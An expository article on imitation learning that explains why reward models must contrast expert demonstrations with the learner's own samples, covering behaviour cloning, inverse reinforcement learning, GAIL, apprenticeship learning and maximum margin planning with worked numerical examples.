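# Learning a reward by contrasting expert demonstrations with the learner's own behaviour

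## The imitation problem and the data being compared

Imitation learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program, the learner, is trained on recorded examples of an expert doing a task. Each example is called a demonstration, and the expert may be a person, a hand-written controller or a stronger model. Engineers use imitation when a task is easier to show than to specify. The usual alternative, reinforcement learning, trains an agent by trial and error to collect as much numerical reward as possible, so somebody first has to define the reward. Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026), in *Principles of Robot Autonomy*, warn that this is hard in practice, that an optimiser can exploit a badly chosen reward, and that free exploration may be costly or unsafe on a real robot. Rewards are also hard to define for language models. Bou, Valdes-Aleman and colleagues (2026), in *Learning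 to Reason from Reference Samples Alone*, point out that a scientist may recognise a good experimental protocol at a glance but have no formula for scoring one.

Demonstrations offer two ways round this problem. Behaviour cloning trains the learner to copy the expert's actions directly. Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward from the expert's behaviour and trains the learner on that reward. One family of inverse reinforcement learning methods trains a reward model, a function that gives behaviour a numerical score, to score the expert's demonstrations above the learner's current behaviour. The learner then trains to raise its score.

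### States, actions and occupancy

A driver crosses a city to work every morning. The state, s, is where the car is and what surrounds it when the driver chooses an action. The action, u, is what the driver does, such as turning left. A policy is the rule for choosing actions. It is usually a probability distribution, where π(u | s) is the probability of action u in state s. A trajectory is the sequence of states and actions recorded over one whole trip.

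If each step earns a reward, the return is the sum over the trip, r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where the discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. People often set γ to 1 for short tasks. Here, the reward for each step is minus the minutes it takes, and the trip has two decisions. On 80% of mornings, the driver takes the ring road and then its only exit. On the other 20%, the driver goes straight into the centre and turns left or right at the square equally often.

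| State | Action | Times per trip | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| First junction | Ring road | 0.8 | 10 |
| First junction | Straight on | 0.2 | 5 |
| Ring road | Exit | 0.8 | 5 |
| Square | Left | 0.1 | 20 |
| Square | Right | 0.1 | 20 |

The third column is the driver's occupancy measure, which is how often the policy visits each state and takes each action there. With a discount, later visits count for less, and many authors rescale the column to add up to one. Multiplying each entry by its minutes and adding the results gives 17, so the average return is −17. Averaging over whole trips, which take 15 minutes by the ring road and 25 through the centre, gives the same figure.

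The average return depends on the policy only through the occupancy measure, whatever rewards the table contains. A learner whose occupancy measure matches the expert's will therefore earn as much as the expert on average, even if nobody ever learns the expert's reward. Adversarial imitation learning uses a classifier to compare the expert's occupancy measure with the learner's; *Adversarial Dual On-Policy Distillation from Expressive Teacher* (2026) gives the standard formula. In practice, the engineer has only samples from each measure.

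### Where a language model fits

A language model writes its answer one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. There are two ways to describe this in terms of states and actions. Either each token is an action and the state is the prompt plus all the tokens so far, or the prompt is the state and the entire answer is a single action. Zhang, Gai and colleagues (2026) explain in *When Does Online Imitation Learning Help in LLM Post-Training?* why treating the answer as a single action loses little. Each token changes the state in a completely predictable way, by being appended to it, and the reward usually depends on the finished answer, for example on whether a sum is correct. The probability of an answer is the product of its token probabilities, so three tokens with probabilities 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5 make an answer with probability 0.36.

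If we treat the whole answer as one action, the occupancy measure is the frequency of the prompt times the probability of the answer given that prompt. If the expert and learner respond to the same prompts, their occupancy measures can differ only in the answer probabilities.

A policy that reasons before answering produces a reasoning trace as well as a final answer. The reference answers that Bou and colleagues use contain no reasoning, so their reward model receives only the prompt and the final answer. What counts as "the behaviour" is therefore partly a choice, but it must appear in both the demonstrations and the policy's outputs.

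### Behaviour cloning and compounding error

Behaviour cloning treats the demonstrations as an ordinary labelled data set, with the state s as input and the expert's action u as the correct label. For discrete actions, the standard loss is −log π(u | s), averaged over the demonstrated pairs. A policy that gives the expert's action a probability of 0.5 has a loss of 0.69 on that pair, and one that gives it 0.9 has a loss of 0.11. For language models, this procedure is called supervised fine-tuning, and the model is trained to give high probability to the expert's answers.

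The method is simple and often good enough. Its classic weakness is that the training states come from the expert's trips, while the learner, once it is driving, meets states that its own actions produce. Dean Pomerleau ran into this problem in the late 1980s with ALVINN, a neural network that steered a van. Human drivers stay close to the middle of the road, so their recordings contain almost no examples of how to get back to it. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (Santana, 2025) lists several things that can push a learner off the expert's path, including a network too small to reproduce the expert's behaviour, too few demonstrations, and noisy sensors. After the first error, the learner is in less familiar states, where it makes more errors and moves further from the path.

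*Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) showed that the learner's expected number of mistakes can grow with the square of the task's length. Suppose the learner errs with probability ε on states the expert visits, and after one error it keeps making mistakes for the rest of the trip. A trip of T steps has T chances to go wrong, and each can lead to up to T further mistakes, so the expected number may reach the order of T²ε. With ε at 0.001 and T at 100, that is about 10 mistakes, whereas an ordinary supervised-learning estimate, Tε, would give 0.1. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) showed that with continuous actions the error can grow exponentially with the task's length, even when the physical system is stable.

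It is less clear that language models suffer from this. In *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (2024), Foster and colleagues proved that if the learner uses the logarithmic loss above and can represent the expert, querying the expert during training brings no worst-case statistical advantage. Zhang and colleagues then tested this on an arithmetic puzzle and two sets of mathematics problems. They trained a base model with reinforcement learning to make an expert, then fine-tuned a fresh copy of the base model on the expert's answers. The copy matched the expert, and letting it practise on its own answers with the expert's feedback added neither accuracy nor speed. When the demonstrations came from outside the model's own family, the fine-tuned model fell well short of the expert. So for language models, the problems with cloning may depend more on what the learner can represent than on the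 length of the answer, though three tasks with fairly small models don't settle it.

The direct way to fix compounding error is to have the expert correct the learner's own mistakes. DAgger, a method from 2011, lets the learner act, has the expert label every state it reached with the right action, and retrains the learner on all the labels collected so far. This works, but the expert has to remain available throughout training. A reward model can take over part of the expert's job because it can score the learner's actions in any state.

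### The loop

The comparison method goes round in five steps.

1. Collect demonstrations. This usually happens once. Wiliński, Liu and Nagpal (2026), in *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans*, used 4,000 answers in their larger setting and 500 in their smaller one, all written by GPT-5.1 for either adults or children.
2. Sample the learner. Run the current policy on the same prompts, or in the same environment, and record what it does. These records are the learner samples.
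3. Fit a reward model to the contrast, so that demonstrations score higher than learner samples. The difference between the two average scores is the reward gap.
4. Improve the policy on that reward by reinforcement learning. Language-model versions commonly add a KL penalty, a cost that grows as the learner's answer probabilities move away from those of a fixed reference policy, often the model as it stood at the start.
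5. Repeat from step 2 with fresh samples.

Step 2 is needed even though the demonstrations already show what is wanted, because without it the objective is one-sided and a reward model can satisfy it by giving everything a high score. Step 5 is needed because the comparison becomes outdated as the learner changes. Wiliński and colleagues note that a reward fitted only against the initial policy can keep rewarding cues that no longer separate the learner from the expert. Repeating the fit produces a refitted reward, whereas stopping after one fit leaves a frozen reward.

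Santana illustrates one turn of the loop with invented scores. The expert's trajectory scores 0.9 and the learner's 0.3. The policy update raises the learner's score to 0.7, and refitting the reward model on the new behaviour lowers it to 0.5, which gives the learner room to improve again. Ideally the loop ends when the reward model can no longer distinguish the learner's behaviour from the expert's. In the simulated humanoid-walking task that Santana reports, a learner trained this way beat behaviour cloning throughout, by the widest margin when demonstrations were few. The method requires a lot of practice in the environment, which is slow in simulation and may be dangerous on a physical machine.

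### What the labels mean

Each item used in step 3 is labelled only by whether it came from the expert. Early in training, "not from the expert" roughly means "bad", because a new learner fails at nearly everything, but this stops being true later. Xu and Denil (2019), in *Positive-Unlabeled Reward Learning*, argue that a learner's attempts are an unlabelled mixture of successes and failures, and that the share of successes rises as the learner improves. A reward model that must still separate these attempts from the expert's demonstrations may rely on features unrelated to the task, such as the lighting in a robot's camera images.

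One remedy is to treat the learner's data as unlabelled and correct for the successes it contains. This correction requires an estimate of the proportion of successes, which the data does not provide. *Offline Learning from Demonstrations and Unlabeled Experience* (2020), which applies the same idea to stored robot trajectories, fixes this proportion at one half.

Behaviour labelled as not from the expert can still be good. In *Right in the Right Way* (2026), a language-model example, the reward model compares human answers with model answers that have already passed an automatic correctness check. Since the model's answers are all correct, the reward model has to learn how people's correct answers differ from them. The expert label is imperfect too, because human demonstrators overshoot turns and hesitate, and the data still counts those moments as expert behaviour.

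### Three answers to one prompt

The smallest useful case has one prompt and three possible answers, a, b and c.

| Answer | Expert's probability | Learner's probability |
|---|---|---|
| a | 0.70 | 0.20 |
| b | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| c | 0.05 | 0.55 |

A hundred demonstrations would contain about 70 copies of a, 25 of b and 5 of c. A hundred learner samples would contain about 20 of a, 25 of b and 55 of c. To match the expert, the learner has to move 0.50 of its probability from c to a and leave b unchanged.

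About 20 of those hundred learner samples are the expert's favourite answer, yet they are still labelled "not from the expert". Answer b appears equally often on both sides, so a sample of b is equally likely to carry either label. The expert gives c one time in twenty, and the table doesn't show whether c is a mistake or a fine answer that the expert rarely uses. Real data are also patchier than the table. A set of only 20 demonstrations would contain no c about 36% of the time.

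With one prompt and one action, errors cannot compound, and behaviour cloning would correct this learner without a reward if it had enough demonstrations. The example is still useful because it is small enough to work out by hand what each method of fitting a reward does with the same two columns.

### From 2000 to 2026

In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell posed the problem of recovering a reward function from observed, optimal behaviour. Four years later, in *Apprenticeship Learning by Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Abbeel and Ng used this approach to train a learner, assuming that the expert's reward is a weighted sum of known features, with driving as their example. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2008) added a probabilistic treatment suited to noisy, imperfect demonstrations. In 2016 Jonathan Ho and Stefano Ermon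 introduced generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), in which a classifier trained to tell expert from learner supplies the reward. GAIL became the usual template for the loop. Researchers tried the idea on small language models from 2018. In 2024 Hao Sun and Mihaela van der Schaar proposed Alignment from Demonstrations, which *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) presents as a way to learn reward models without collecting pairwise human preferences. *Escaping the Verifier* (2025) trained a reasoning policy against a critic that also reasons. By October 2026 Bou and colleagues were using the score of a jointly trained judge as the only reward for a reasoning model. With a capable enough judge and enough training, this matched reinforcement learning that used exact correctness checks as the reward in multiplication, a coding puzzle and a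 chemistry task.

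## Why rewarding expert behaviour alone fails

The simplest way to fit a reward model to demonstrations is to adjust it until their average score is as high as possible. If r(x, y) is the score of answer y to prompt x, the one-sided objective is

J(r) = the average of r(x, y) over the demonstrations,

and training looks for the r that makes J largest. This sounds reasonable, since the expert's answers are good and ought to score well. But learner samples appear nowhere in J, and neither does any other behaviour.

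### The proof

Suppose scores must lie between 0 and 1. The average score of the demonstrated answers then cannot exceed 1. A reward model that gives 1 to every possible answer reaches that limit, so this constant reward is optimal. Any other optimal reward must also give 1 to every demonstrated answer, but it can give all other answers any score in that range.

If the reward is unbounded, no reward maximises the objective J. Adding a positive constant k to every score gives J(r + k) = J(r) + k, so J can increase without limit while the policy learns nothing new about which answer to prefer.

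If each answer has its own adjustable score, the derivative of J with respect to the score of y is the share of demonstrations that are y. This share is never negative, so no update lowers any score. In a neural network the answers share weights, so raising one score may lower another, but the drop does not increase J. Many networks also end in a bias, a number added to every output. The derivative of J with respect to that bias is always 1, so every update raises the bias, which pushes all the scores up together.

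For the three answers a, b and c, which the expert gives with probabilities 0.70, 0.25 and 0.05,

J = 0.70 r(a) + 0.25 r(b) + 0.05 r(c).

Start every score at 0.5, cap scores at 1 and take gradient steps of size 0.1.

| Steps | r(a) | r(b) | r(c) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 8 | 1.00 | 0.70 | 0.54 |
| 20 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| 100 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

At step 8 the order is right, and an engineer who stopped there might think the method worked, but the order is right only because of when training stopped. By step 100 the rare answer c scores as high as a, the expert's favourite. The learner, which gives c 55% of the time, has an average score of 1, so the reward gap is zero and the reward does not push policy training to move any probability from c to a. Without the cap, the result can be worse. Scores of 100 for a and b and 200 for c give J = 105, far above the 0.70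 from scoring a at 1 and the others at 0, and they would push the learner towards c.

Subtracting the learner's average score changes the three coefficients to 0.50, 0 and −0.50. Now raising the score of c makes the objective worse.

### Clipping and weight decay

Clipping the scores bounds them, but a reward that gives every behaviour the maximum score is then optimal. Clipping the gradients only reduces how fast the scores grow.

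Weight decay does change the solution. It subtracts a penalty from J equal to λ/2 times the sum of the squared weights. For a score that is a weighted sum of features plus a bias, the best bias is then 1/λ, and the best weight on each feature is that feature's average value in the demonstrations divided by λ. The scores stay finite and can differ between answers. With one feature per answer, a scores higher than b, and b higher than c.

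These weights depend only on what is common in the demonstrations. Suppose 50% of the expert's answers and 90% of the learner's contain a worked example. The weight on worked examples is positive, so policy training pushes the learner towards 100%, further from the expert's 50%. Comparing the demonstrations with learner samples would have made the weight negative.

In a deep network, weight decay can even favour the flat solution. The evidence comes from one-class classification, in which engineers train a detector only on normal examples to flag abnormal ones. Deep SVDD, a well-known method of this kind, trains a network to map normal examples close to a chosen centre point. *Constrained Adaptive Projection with Pretrained Features for Anomaly Detection* (2021) points out that a network whose weights are all zero maps every input to the same point. If that point is the centre, both the fitting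 loss and the weight-decay penalty are zero. According to the survey *One-Class Classification* (2021), the designers of Deep SVDD had to fix the centre in advance and remove the bias terms to avoid trivial solutions, and advised against bounded activation functions. Their loss already included weight decay. *Interpretable Maximum Margin Deep Anomaly Detection* (2026) still lists this collapse as the method's first weakness.

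*A Tutorial on Energy-Based Learning* (LeCun, Chopra and colleagues, 2006) describes models that give each possible answer an energy, which is low for good answers and so behaves like a reward with its sign reversed. The tutorial's "energy loss" lowers the energy of the correct answer but has no term that raises the others. With some architectures, the energy collapses to zero everywhere. The loss works only if the architecture raises the other energies whenever the correct one falls. Ordinary regression meets this condition because its energy is the squared distance between the model's prediction and a candidate answer, and the prediction can't move towards one answer without moving away from others. A freely adjustable reward model can raise the reward for expert behaviour without lowering it for anything else.

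### When every policy is optimal

Inverse reinforcement learning also has a flat-reward problem, which *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* calls degeneracy. The task is to find a reward under which the expert's policy is optimal, meaning that no other policy earns a higher return. If the reward is zero everywhere, every policy earns zero, so a zero reward meets this condition whatever the expert does.

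The Gradient's *Learning from humans* gives the exact condition that Ng and Russell derived. Number the actions so that the expert takes action 1 in every state. Let the vector R hold the reward of each state, and let the matrices P₁ and Pₐ hold the probabilities of each next state after action 1 and after some other action a. The expert is optimal if and only if, for every other action a,

(P₁ − Pₐ)(I − γP₁)⁻¹R ≥ 0.

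The term (I − γP₁)⁻¹R gives the value of each state, which is the discounted return from following the expert from there on. The inequality therefore requires the expert's action to lead, on average, to states at least as valuable as those the alternative leads to. If R = 0, both sides are zero and the inequality holds. A constant reward k gives every state the value k/(1 − γ), so all actions lead to equally valuable states and the left side is again zero. The constant-reward case assumes that all policies run for the same length of time. If the learner can end the task early, a positive constant reward gives longer runs a higher return.

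A flat reward appears in both failures, but for different reasons. The one-sided objective lacks a comparison, so a flat reward at the maximum value optimises it. Inverse reinforcement learning compares the expert with every alternative, but its optimality condition allows ties. Flat rewards therefore satisfy it along with the true reward and many others, and a further criterion is needed to distinguish between them. LeCun and colleagues find the same weakness in the perceptron loss, which compares the correct answer with the model's current best answer but requires no gap between them, and so doesn't rule out flat energies.

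Ng and Russell's remedy was to pick the reward that most clearly separates the expert from other policies. They maximised the difference in value between the expert's action and the next-best one, and capped the size of the rewards so that this difference could not grow indefinitely. They also penalised the total size of the rewards, which tends to leave only a few states with non-zero rewards. The penalty alone would favour zero reward everywhere, so any non-zero rewards come from maximising the difference.

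For the realistic case, where only recorded trajectories of the expert are available and not the whole policy, "Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning" assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of known features. Its procedure starts with one random policy. It picks the weights that maximise the difference between the expert's value and the values of the policies generated so far, trains a new policy on the resulting reward, adds that policy to the set and repeats. Inverse reinforcement learning therefore already compared the expert with the learner's own behaviour in 2000.

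### Excluding flat rewards

In the running example, the expert gives each of the three answers some of the time. Its expected reward is an average of the three answers' rewards, which can equal the highest of them only if all three are the same. The expert is therefore optimal only under a flat reward, so the optimality condition has only degenerate solutions here.

Regularised inverse reinforcement learning avoids this problem by assuming that the expert cares about something besides reward. *Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Jeon, Su and colleagues, 2020) subtracts a strongly convex penalty on the policy from the policy's return. The usual penalty amounts to a bonus for entropy, which measures how evenly a policy spreads its probability across actions. Every reward then has exactly one optimal policy. Under a flat reward, that policy chooses actions uniformly at random, so a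 flat reward can explain only an expert who does the same.

The method picks the reward that maximises the expert's regularised return minus the highest regularised return any policy could earn, which is the return of a learner fully trained on the same reward. The difference can't exceed zero, because the expert is one of the policies. In the three-answer example, with the entropy bonus at full weight, a reward of zero for every answer gives the expert 0.75 and the uniform policy 1.10, a difference of −0.35. Setting each reward to the logarithm of the expert's probability, which gives −0.36 for a, −1.39 for b and −3.00 for c, brings the difference to zero.

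The regulariser does not fix the overall level of the scores. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (2021) notes that adding a constant to the reward leaves the regularised optimal policy unchanged. This is harmless because the differences between answers stay the same, but a raw score cannot be interpreted on its own.

*A Unified Linear Programming Framework for Offline Reward Learning from Human Demonstrations* (Kim, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) uses recorded expert trajectories to estimate the whole set of rewards, each between −1 and 1, under which the expert is optimal or nearly so. It deals with the ambiguity among these rewards afterwards. Linear constraints describe the set, which makes it easy to search. The set always contains the zero reward. The engineer can set how far from optimal the expert may be. A tighter limit gives a better guarantee, but too tight a limit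 tends to leave trivial rewards.

To choose one reward from the set, Kim and colleagues collect trajectories from a policy clearly worse than the expert, such as one that acts at random, and maximise the reward gap between the two policies. In simulations with ten states and two actions, a few of these trajectories were enough to find a useful reward. Human comparisons of trajectories can serve a similar purpose if they include a margin. Requiring one trajectory to score at least δ > 0 more than another excludes every reward that scores them equally.

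Using a random policy for comparison is convenient but can be misleading. It would give each of the three answers a third of the time, so the reward gap would have coefficients of 0.37 for a, −0.08 for b and −0.28 for c. The negative coefficient penalises b, even though the actual learner gives b exactly as often as the expert does.

Even a reward that isn't flat may contain very little information about bad behaviour if it is learned from the expert alone. Castro, Li and Zhang (2019), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Ranked Experts*, prove this with a single choice among three actions. The expert always takes the best one. A reward of 1 for that action and 0 for the other two explains the expert's behaviour perfectly, but one of the two could be a small mistake and the other a disaster. A learner early in training makes mistakes all the time, so it needs to know which are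 worse. In a simulated grid where even rows were better than odd ones, the optimal route didn't reveal the difference. Castro and colleagues added demonstrations from ranked, weaker policies, and the policy trained on the resulting reward did at least 20% better than one from Abbeel and Ng's method. The proof doesn't depend on the experiments, but the study is small. A conference rejected it in 2011, and Castro writes in its preamble that it would need much more work before review.

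### Methods that appear to need only the expert

Several successful methods penalise other behaviour only implicitly, so they seem to be exceptions. Behaviour cloning, the most obvious example, explicitly raises only the probability of demonstrated answers, but because probabilities must sum to one, this lowers the probability of other answers. In the running example, cloning raises the probabilities of a and b, which reduces the learner's probability of c from 0.55 to 0.05 without anyone labelling c as bad. When a model computes its probabilities from scores, the same constraint appears as a term that pushes down the scores of all answers, most strongly those with high probability under the model. LeCun and colleagues call this term contrastive. Adding a constant to all the scores doesn't help, because it leaves the probabilities unchanged.

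Support estimation is a harder case. The support of the expert's policy is the set of state-action pairs to which it gives nonzero probability. *Random Expert Distillation* (Wang, Ciliberto and colleagues, 2019) builds a fixed reward from an estimate of this set, using two neural networks. The target network has fixed random weights. The predictor network is trained to reproduce the target's output, but only on the expert's state-action pairs. The reward for a pair is exp(−σL), where L is the squared prediction error and σ sets the scale. A pair like those in the demonstrations has an error near 0 and a reward near 1. If σ is 1, an unfamiliar pair with an error of 3 gets a reward of 0.05.

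The predictor is trained only to match the target on expert behaviour. Unfamiliar behaviour scores badly only because the predictor has not learned to match the target there. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a powerful enough optimiser could recover the target network exactly. The error would then be zero everywhere, and every behaviour would earn a reward of 1. Ordinary gradient descent did not do this in their experiments, so the method depends on the predictor generalising imperfectly. They also tried an autoencoder, a network that learns to reproduce its own input and can do so trivially by copying everything. A penalty on squared weights did help in that case, probably because copying requires sizeable weights while a constant output requires none.

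Support also doesn't measure how often the expert chooses each action. The expert in the running example gives all three answers, so a perfect support estimate would score a, b and c at 1 each. Wang and colleagues accept that the reward is flat when the expert covers every action, but reply that behaviour cloning would work anyway with unlimited data.

The method can work well when the expert is more consistent. On simulated robots with four demonstrations, random expert distillation roughly equalled GAIL on a hopping task (3,626 points against 3,614) but did worse on a running task (3,072 against 4,516). In a driving simulator with a single human demonstration, it averaged 4,825 of a possible 7,485 units before a collision, compared with 795 for GAIL. The driving reward also included a hand-designed penalty for ending a run far from the expert's behaviour, so the estimate of support can't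 explain the whole result.

Two of the robot tasks needed behaviour cloning to give the policy a reasonable start, whereas GAIL could begin from a random policy. Wang and colleagues suspect that a reward encourages better exploration when it changes with the learner. Later work partly supports this. *Support-weighted Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2020) found that performance suffers when expert data is sparse. *Coupled Distributional Random Expert Distillation for World Model Online Imitation Learning* (2025) reports that the method may struggle when the learner starts far from the expert. It proposes estimating the learner's distribution as well as the expert's, which restores the comparison between the two.

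*SQIL* (Reddy, Dragan and Levine, 2019) uses a fixed reward instead of learning one. Every step in a demonstration gets a reward of 1, and every step the learner takes gets 0, even if the expert would have done the same thing. The algorithm trains a function Q(s, u) to estimate the total future reward after taking action u in state s. Half of each training batch comes from demonstrations and half from the learner's experience. The learner picks actions with probability proportional to exp(Q).

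The comparison comes from the batches, which are half expert demonstrations and half the learner's own behaviour. The running example has only one step, so Q(y) settles at the average label of the copies of y across the two halves. This is 0.70/(0.70 + 0.20) = 0.78 for a, 0.50 for b, and 0.05/(0.05 + 0.55) = 0.08 for c. Without the learner's half, all three would settle at 1, which is the one-sided failure again. Reddy and colleagues keep the halves equal so that the effective reward for imitation does not fall to zero as the learner improves.

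In longer tasks, Q-learning also propagates value from later states to earlier ones. An action that leads back to a state the expert visited gets a high value, even if no demonstration contains that action. In a racing game, Reddy and colleagues turned the car sideways at the start, a position absent from the demonstrations. SQIL steered back onto the track and scored 375, compared with 480 for the expert and −45 for behaviour cloning, which tended to drive straight onto the grass.

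Another experiment, on a simulated lunar lander, directly tested the need for the comparison by training without any of the learner's own samples. When the lander began where the expert had begun, this version succeeded 87% of the time, against 88% for the full method. When it began somewhere new, this version succeeded 12% of the time, against 89% for the full method and 7% for behaviour cloning. Expert data alone was therefore enough from familiar starting points but rarely worked from new ones. Replacing the learner's samples with samples from a random policy gave a success rate of 47%.

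## Fitting the reward to the widest gap in average score

The simplest contrastive objective is the reward gap itself, G(r), which is the demonstrations' average score minus the learner samples' average score.

Training looks for the reward that makes G largest. A constant reward earns nothing here, because adding a number to every score raises both averages equally. In the running example, each answer's coefficient is the expert's probability minus the learner's, so

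G = 0.50 r(a) + 0 × r(b) − 0.50 r(c).

If scores must lie between 0 and 1, the best reward gives 1 to a and 0 to c, and the gap is 0.50. Answer b can have any score, since it adds the same amount to both averages. The gap is also the total variation distance between the expert's and learner's distributions, which is the amount of probability that must move to turn one into the other.

Without a limit on the scores, G has no maximum. Multiplying every score by ten multiplies the gap by ten, so any reward that separates the two data sets even slightly can be scaled up indefinitely. The order of the answers stays right, but the size of the scores depends mostly on how long training ran.

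The best reward also gives the direction of the correction but not its size. Suppose b gets a score of 0.5. A learner that trains fully on this reward will answer a every time, whereas the expert does so 70% of the time. Refitting the reward against this new learner changes the coefficients to −0.30, 0.25 and 0.05, so a now gets the lowest score.

### Apprenticeship learning

Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, avoid this swing by keeping every policy the learner has tried. They assume that the reward for a state is w·φ(s), where φ(s) is a list of k known features, each between 0 and 1, and w holds their weights. The expected return of a policy π is then w·μ(π), where

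μ(π) = the expected value of φ(s₀) + γφ(s₁) + γ²φ(s₂) + …

The policy's feature expectations are written μ(π). Averaging over the demonstrations gives an estimate of the expert's, μ_E. The reward gap between the expert and the policy is then w·(μ_E − μ(π)). By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, its size is at most the length of w times the distance between μ_E and μ(π). If that distance is at most ε, the reward gap is at most ε for every reward with weights of length 1 or less. If the features can express the expert's true reward, it is one of these rewards, so the learner can do nearly as well as the expert.

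The algorithm has five steps.

1. Pick any starting policy and compute its feature expectations.
2. Find the weights, of length at most 1, that maximise the smallest gap between the expert and any policy found so far. Call this smallest gap t.
3. Stop if t is at most ε.
4. Otherwise, train a new policy by reinforcement learning on the reward w·φ(s).
5. Compute the new policy's feature expectations, add it to the set and return to step 2.

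Step 2 is the same calculation as fitting a support vector machine, a classifier that places its boundary as far as possible from both classes. Arbital's *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry* describes the result as a classifier that can tell the expert apart from every strategy found so far. The running example takes three rounds with one feature for each answer.

| Round | Weights on a, b, c | Smallest gap t | New policy |
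|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.71, 0, −0.71 | 0.71 | Always a |
| 2 | −0.17, 0.78, −0.60 | 0.22 | Always b |
| 3 | None separates them | 0 | Stop |

By round 3, a mixture of the policies matches the expert exactly. Out of every 22 answers, 2 come from the original learner, 15 from "always a" and 5 from "always b", which gives the expert's 0.70, 0.25 and 0.05. In longer tasks, the learner picks one policy from the mixture at the start of each run and follows it to the end. If step 2 had compared the expert only with the latest policy, the learner would have alternated between "always a" and "always b" forever.

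The second set of weights ranks b highest, although the expert prefers a. These weights correct what the earlier policies got wrong and don't describe what the expert values. Abbeel and Ng note that their guarantee depends on matching the features, and that the algorithm may never recover the true reward. Castro and colleagues found the recovered weights unreliable in their grid experiment and blamed the random starting policy for much of the variation.

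Abbeel and Ng tested the method in a highway simulator. One of them drove for two minutes in each of five styles, including a careful style and one that hit as many cars as possible. After 30 rounds, they inspected the policies and chose one for each style. The reward's weight on collisions was −0.08 for the careful style and 0.23 for the car-hitting style. Every learned policy reproduced the general style, but the details matched less closely. In the car-hitting style, the human driver spent 47% of the time in the middle lane and the learned policy spent 32%. There was no true reward to measure against, so the evidence is mostly qualitative.

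### Maximum margin planning

Apprenticeship learning looks for one margin t over all the earlier policies, whether a policy nearly matches the expert or drives off the road. Ratliff, Bagnell and Zinkevich (2006), in *Maximum Margin Planning*, require a larger margin over behaviour that is less like the expert's. For every possible path y, they ask for

w·f(expert's path) ≥ w·f(y) + L(y),

where f(y) adds up the features along the path and L(y) measures how far it departs from the expert's. L might count the places on y that the expert did not visit. A path with 20 such places must then score at least 20 points below the expert's, while a path with two need only score two points below. A flat reward fails this test immediately. Among the weights that pass, the method prefers the smallest, and it allows violations at a price because real demonstrations can conflict.

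A map has too many paths to check one by one, so the algorithm adds L to the current reward and runs an ordinary route planner, which returns the path that violates the requirement most. This path is a difficult comparison because it scores well under the current reward but differs from the expert's. The algorithm then shifts the weights towards the features of the expert's path and away from those of the planner's path.

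In the three-answer example, suppose that a is the demonstration and the loss is 0.2 for b and 1 for c. The reward must then score b at least 0.2 below a, and c at least 1 below a. This constrains b's score relative to a more tightly than the plain gap did, but 25 of every 100 demonstrations are copies of b, and these require b to score above a. Maximum margin planning is designed to find a reward whose best path resembles the expert's. Its objective doesn't require reproducing a 70/25/5 split, so it suits route planning better than tasks where variety matters.

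Ratliff and colleagues trained maximum margin planning on overhead images of terrain. One example path taught the planner to follow roads in a region it had not trained on, and a different example taught it to stay hidden among trees. On laser data from a helicopter, they also trained a classifier to predict the expert's next move. It was right 70% to 85% of the time, but its complete routes matched the expert's poorly. Costs learned from hand-labelled regions also produced worse routes than maximum margin planning.

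### Playing against the reward

A learner that matches a bad expert's features will be about as bad as the expert. Syed and Schapire, in *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning* (2007), avoid this limit by assuming that people know whether more of each feature is good or bad. They define the features so that more is always better, so no weight is negative, and make the weights sum to 1. Learning becomes a game in which an opponent chooses the weights that make the learner look worst relative to the expert, and the learner chooses the mixture of policies that does best against those weights. The learner can always do at least as well as the expert, because some policy does so for any fixed weights, and von Neumann's minimax theorem shows that the order in which the players choose does not change the value of the game.

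The algorithm starts with equal weights on the features and trains a policy on the resulting reward. It then reduces each weight, with the largest cuts for features where the learner does best relative to the expert, so the next policy concentrates on features where the learner is behind. The number of rounds needed grows with ln k, where k is the number of features, compared with k ln k in Abbeel and Ng's analysis.

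In a driving simulator, Syed and Schapire used an expert who drove slowly and tried to crash, with 2.23 collisions and 8 off-road events per second. Abbeel and Ng's method copied this behaviour. The game method drove at medium speed with no collisions and never left the road. It also produced the same figures without an expert, which suggests that the improvement came from knowing which features were good and that the demonstrations contributed little. An engineer who doesn't know whether a feature is good or bad can include both the feature and its negative, and the method then goes back to imitating the expert.

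### How the reward class sets the distance

The largest gap over a class of rewards measures how far apart the expert and learner are. If the class contains the negative of every reward in it, this measure is an integral probability metric. Syed and Schapire's class lacks these negatives, so the largest gap can be zero or negative even when the policies differ. *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning with Neural Networks* (2020) notes that this happens when the learner does at least as well as the expert under every reward in the class.

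*Wasserstein Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Xiao, Ziesche and colleagues, 2019) lists three standard classes, which the table applies to the running example. For the Wasserstein row, we assume the answers lie on a line, with b one unit from a and c one unit beyond b.

| Permitted rewards | Distance | Scores of a, b, c | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between 0 and 1 | Total variation | 1, any, 0 | 0.50 |
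| Change by at most 1 per unit of distance | Wasserstein | 2, 1, 0 | 1.00 |
| Weighted features, weights of length at most 1 | Maximum mean discrepancy | 0.71, 0, −0.71 | 0.71 |

Total variation ignores how similar the answers are. This is a problem for continuous data such as joint angles, where a demonstration and a learner sample are almost never identical. A reward limited only by its range can give 1 to every recorded demonstration and 0 to every learner sample, even if each pair differs only slightly. The gap is then 1 whether the robot is nearly right or far off. *On Imitation in Mean-field Games* (2023) uses total variation for its analysis but reports no known practical imitation method built on it.

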